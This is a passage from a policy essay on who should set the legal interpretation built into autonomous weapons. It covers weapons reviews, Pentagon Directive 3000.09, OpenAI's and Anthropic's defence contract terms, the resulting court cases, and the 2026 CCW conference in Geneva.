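Acting only where all readings agree has few drawbacks in targeting, at least legally. It makes less sense in content policy, where leaving a post up and removing it can each wrong somebody. In triage it may be impossible, since a ventilator has to go to one patient or another. Weighting the readings is easier to defend in content policy than in targeting, because the company can reverse its worst results. A social media company can also apply different countries' rules to users in different places, without the risk that someone will choose a drone for the rules it follows.

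### What weapons could borrow

The practice of recording reasons transfers well to autonomous systems, because officials can write the reasons before deployment, without time pressure. A record should name the reading the system follows, the person who chose it and the alternatives they rejected. Kolt and colleagues note that giving reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its officials in real time. They also warn that current methods for explaining AI outputs often fail to capture the actual reasons for them, so an explanation the model generates after an attack cannot replace the officials' record.

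An army could publish invented edge cases, like those an auditor might test, and state how its systems treat each one and why. The Oversight Board does something similar when it publishes its decisions. Bomb-makers would learn something from the army's cases, but so would allies, courts and civilians who want to know what could make them a target.

Reassessment only partly carries over to drones, because a drone can recheck its target before it fires but not afterwards. The army should also review the setting whenever its legal position or the conflict changes.

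Armies should not adopt the social media companies' practice of acting first and correcting later, which depends on being able to reverse the action, as a company does when it restores a post. Armies also can't offer an appeal to the person affected, since telling the electrician that a drone has selected him would give him time to escape. An army could warn a whole town that it treats bomb assembly as participation in hostilities, which would give him notice but not a hearing.

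Meta's habit of rewriting a rule within days is useful for weapons only when the new rule is narrower. A commander who sees the system selecting the wrong people should be able to narrow its settings immediately. Widening them should take as much approval as setting them did, because a commander who is short of targets can find a broader reading of the law.

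## Who has authority to fix the meaning

Someone has to choose one of the six policies and approve its settings. In the electrician's case, that could be the state that owns the drone, the commander who launches it, the company that wrote its software, a court, or a group of states negotiating a treaty.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state chooses its own reviewers, typically military lawyers advised by engineers, and doesn't have to publish their findings. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

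Someone reviewing an ordinary rifle doesn't have to consider whom soldiers will shoot with it, because the soldiers decide that later. An autonomous drone's targeting settings make part of that decision in advance, so its review has to cover those settings as well as the warhead. But Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon only against the law that applies to that state, so an American reviewer might approve a setting that lets the drone target people assembling bombs, while a reviewer whose government follows the ICRC would reject it.

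Testing can't show which of them is right about the law, but it can separate legal disagreement from engineering error. Suppose lawyers label 1,000 recorded scenes under both readings, and the labels differ in 150 of them. The drone follows the American reading and makes 20 mistakes, all in scenes where the readings agree:

| | Scenes | Correct by the American labels | Correct by the ICRC labels |
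|---|---|---|---|
| Readings agree | 850 | 830 | 830 |
| Readings differ | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 830 (83%) |

Engineers can work on the 20 mistakes, but they can close the 15-point gap between the two scores only by changing the legal reading. A reviewer who reported only the 98% would therefore leave out that legal choice.

A reviewer can also check the recorded reasons for the setting and the controls on widening it. If someone later changes the definition of a participant, the old approval shouldn't cover the new definition, even though the drone looks the same.

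The obvious weakness of weapons reviews is their lack of independence, since reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers concluded. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not discuss its special review process for autonomous weapons "with regard to any particular weapon system".

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

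The Defense Department created that special process in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the first major update, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the drafting of the original. An office must pass a review by senior officials before developing an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies. Officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, in a provision summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

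The directive's central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no official definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recounts that the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is a reasonable argument for a flexible standard. A gun that shoots down missiles may need only a sailor to switch it on and watch it, while a drone that hunts individuals in a town presumably needs much more human judgment. But without a definition, nobody outside the department can tell whether a given weapon complies.

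Even officials describe the requirement inconsistently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official claims that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy.

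A clearer definition might not help the electrician anyway, because the phrase concerns how much people decide, and his case depends on which reading of bomb assembly they choose. Officers could exercise plenty of judgment over a drone that follows either reading.

### The 2026 argument over the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December the department did not appear to have published a revision, though it may have issued one privately.

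People who want better definitions disagree about how far to go. Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify how they apply to current weapons and to AI agents that plan operations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as if the drone were the weapon, when the decision to strike increasingly comes from software that commands many drones. The paper would count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This change is sensible because otherwise a developer could move the targeting decision from the drone to a server and perhaps escape the review. The new definition still wouldn't cover a tool like Lavender as long as an officer approves each name, even in 20 seconds.

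Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the current text can already adapt to new technology. He would like Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a similar argument that Congress, not the executive alone, should set limits on AI in national security.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, in which the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fix the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill repeats the phrase but adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it that month.

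The draft requires weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict but does not choose between readings of it. Its record-keeping requirement is probably the most useful part for a contested threshold, since an investigator could work out from the records which reading a weapon applied. A testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

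Congress could define direct participation for American forces, and its definition would have more democratic authority than one in a directive. But the definition would not bind allies or enemies, and most of the people American drones might attack cannot vote in American elections.

### The commander

The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". A commander knows the mission, has the authority to order an attack and may face trial for an unlawful one. These are good reasons to let commanders decide where and when to use a drone, but they don't justify letting each commander, or each drone's crew, choose how to interpret direct participation in hostilities.

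A commander may also not know what he has approved. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, and Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the commander would be responsible if doing so broke the law.

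The electrician's case raises the same difficulty if an officer signs an order without noticing that the drone's settings cover bomb-makers. Commanders also rely on factual labels that others have assigned. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. At a minimum, a commander needs a plain description of everyone the setting covers.

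### The developer and "all lawful purposes"

Developers know best what their systems do reliably, and their choices often determine how a legal threshold is read in practice. The American government has moved to stop them from adding their own limits. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he also told the department in that memo to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

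On 27 February OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", but forbids letting them direct autonomous weapons unaided wherever a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

This is encoding by reference. The parties set a limit by naming other texts instead of writing it out, so a reader has to consult those texts to find it. The law of war contains no general rule that a human must approve each attack. Department policy means mainly Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons and requires only "appropriate" human judgment. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the department that signed the contract decides what it means.

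Besides this clause, OpenAI relies on keeping its models on cloud servers and off the weapons, on filters that it can update, and on the involvement of staff with security clearances. It says its contract can't support fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its link, but not of a server that selects targets and sends orders to connected drones, which is the arrangement CSIS wants the directive to cover. OpenAI's filters might still block such a use.

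### Static and dynamic reference

Two people can follow the same reference and reach different law if the law changes after signing. A static reference means the law as it stood on a particular date. A dynamic reference means the law as it stands whenever someone applies it, including later amendments and interpretations:

| What happens after signing | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|
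| The department loosens its directive | The old text still limits the company's system | The looser text applies |
| Government lawyers reinterpret the same words | Depends on whether the parties recorded what they meant | The new interpretation applies |
| The department adopts a stricter policy | The contract keeps the old limit, though the department must still follow its own policy | The stricter policy applies |

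OpenAI reads its contract as static, saying that it refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today" and that later changes therefore can't loosen the limits. The published wording best supports this reading for the requirement to test AI before deployment, which cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The permission for "all lawful purposes" and the clause on human control have no date. Other parts of the contract may supply one, but OpenAI has published only extracts.

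This difference matters in practice because the president has ordered an update to the directive. If the revision drops a testing requirement, a static contract would keep that requirement in place for OpenAI's models, but it would no longer apply to a supplier with a dynamic contract.

Even when the wording is frozen, its interpretation can still change. Tillipman's main criticism is that OpenAI's approach leaves interpretation to the Pentagon, which is often the only interpreter when it matters. The government's secret opinion treated drug smuggling as part of an armed conflict without any amendment to a treaty. If the department decided that a lower level of human judgment was "appropriate", it could say that the 2023 text had always allowed it.

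Tillipman makes a similar point about language the parties added on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Officials might argue that the clause doesn't cover information about Americans that a broader task produces incidentally.

The company's remedies are also slow. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it, but as Tillipman notes, the forbidden use would already have happened. She cites a report that the government would have used its powers to keep Anthropic's model, Claude, if the company had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. She has more confidence in OpenAI's filters, which might prevent a forbidden use instead of punishing it afterwards, but she asks which term prevails if a filter blocks something the government considers lawful. The June memorandum suggests the government's answer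 by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Defenders of referring to the law have a good argument about legitimacy. Voters can replace a government and legislatures can amend a statute, but nobody outside a company elects its managers. OpenAI presents its agreement partly as cooperation with the democratic process. On this view, a dynamic reference, which follows the law as it changes, is more democratic than a fixed one, because a company that froze the law of 2026 would limit what later governments could do.

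Static reference isn't always more protective either. If a supplier's 2022 contract had frozen the department's view of how to treat doubt about civilian status, it would have preserved the position that the law contains no presumption of that status. The department abandoned that position in 2023.

It seems better to base a weapon's settings on the government's interpretation of the law as of a stated date. A drone that automatically adopted the latest interpretation could begin attacking a new class of people without anyone having reviewed the change. If the law becomes stricter, the army can narrow the settings at once.

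### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and would not rely on a reference to the law instead. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Anthropic says its defence contracts never included either use.

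The government argued that a vendor should not restrict lawful operations, because commanders can't renegotiate a contract during a battle and soldiers could die if a model refused an order or stopped working. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, makes a moderate version of this argument. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but holds that a company shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a system it supplies if the military depends on it.

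After Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. He used two statutes, which is why Anthropic (2026) had to bring separate cases, as its appeal brief explains. The courts disagreed:

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
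| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Claim that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views | Accepted | Rejected |

In August Judge Rita Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind these measures "slim".

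The appeals court deferred much more to the government. According to Defense News, the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The August ruling did not remove the designation under the other statute.

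The Pentagon is right that no supplier should be able to switch off a system during an operation. A restriction both sides agree on beforehand, and which the supplier can't change during the mission, needn't create that danger. The army would know what the system won't do and could plan around it, as it plans around the limits allies place on the use of their troops.

The argument from lawfulness is less convincing where the law is contested, because the customer then decides what is lawful. Anthropic's alternative also requires interpretation, because "fully autonomous" has no agreed boundary and the company would have to decide which weapons the term covers. A company can reasonably decide what to sell and say what its product can't do reliably, but it has no authority to decide for an army whether bomb-makers are lawful targets.

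### Courts

Both courts decided whether the government had used its purchasing powers lawfully, which is typical of what courts can settle. Neither ruled on what an autonomous weapon is or how much human judgment it requires. Courts can enforce their rulings and must give reasons for them, but they can rule only when a case within their powers comes before them.

Judges also hesitate to overrule the military. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a contained financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Targeting decisions are even harder to challenge in an American court. In 2010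 a federal judge dismissed a father's lawsuit to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen, without deciding whether the killing would be lawful.

Israel's Supreme Court interpreted "direct participation in hostilities" in 2006, so courts can fix the term's meaning for their own state. If an American court did the same, engineers would have an authoritative answer for American drones. But the ruling might come years after the drones first flew, and it would not settle the meaning for an ally's drones.

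### The Geneva conference

Only states acting together could fix one meaning for all of them. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a decision.

The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.

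The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons and also raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and again asked for "meaningful human control".

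The states that favour a treaty outnumber those that oppose one, but a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the armies most likely to use such weapons. Even a treaty that every state joined might not help the electrician. The experts' 2025 working text called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and largely repeated IHL's existing duties without defining direct participation in hostilities. If the next draft does the same, both sides in the dispute over bomb assembly could sign it without changing their interpretations.

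Defining "direct participation in hostilities" would mean reopening an argument that the ICRC's experts could not settle by 2009. A more achievable rule would require each state to record which reading it encodes in its weapons and disclose it to the other members. States that want secrecy would resist even that, but they could accept it without giving up their own reading.
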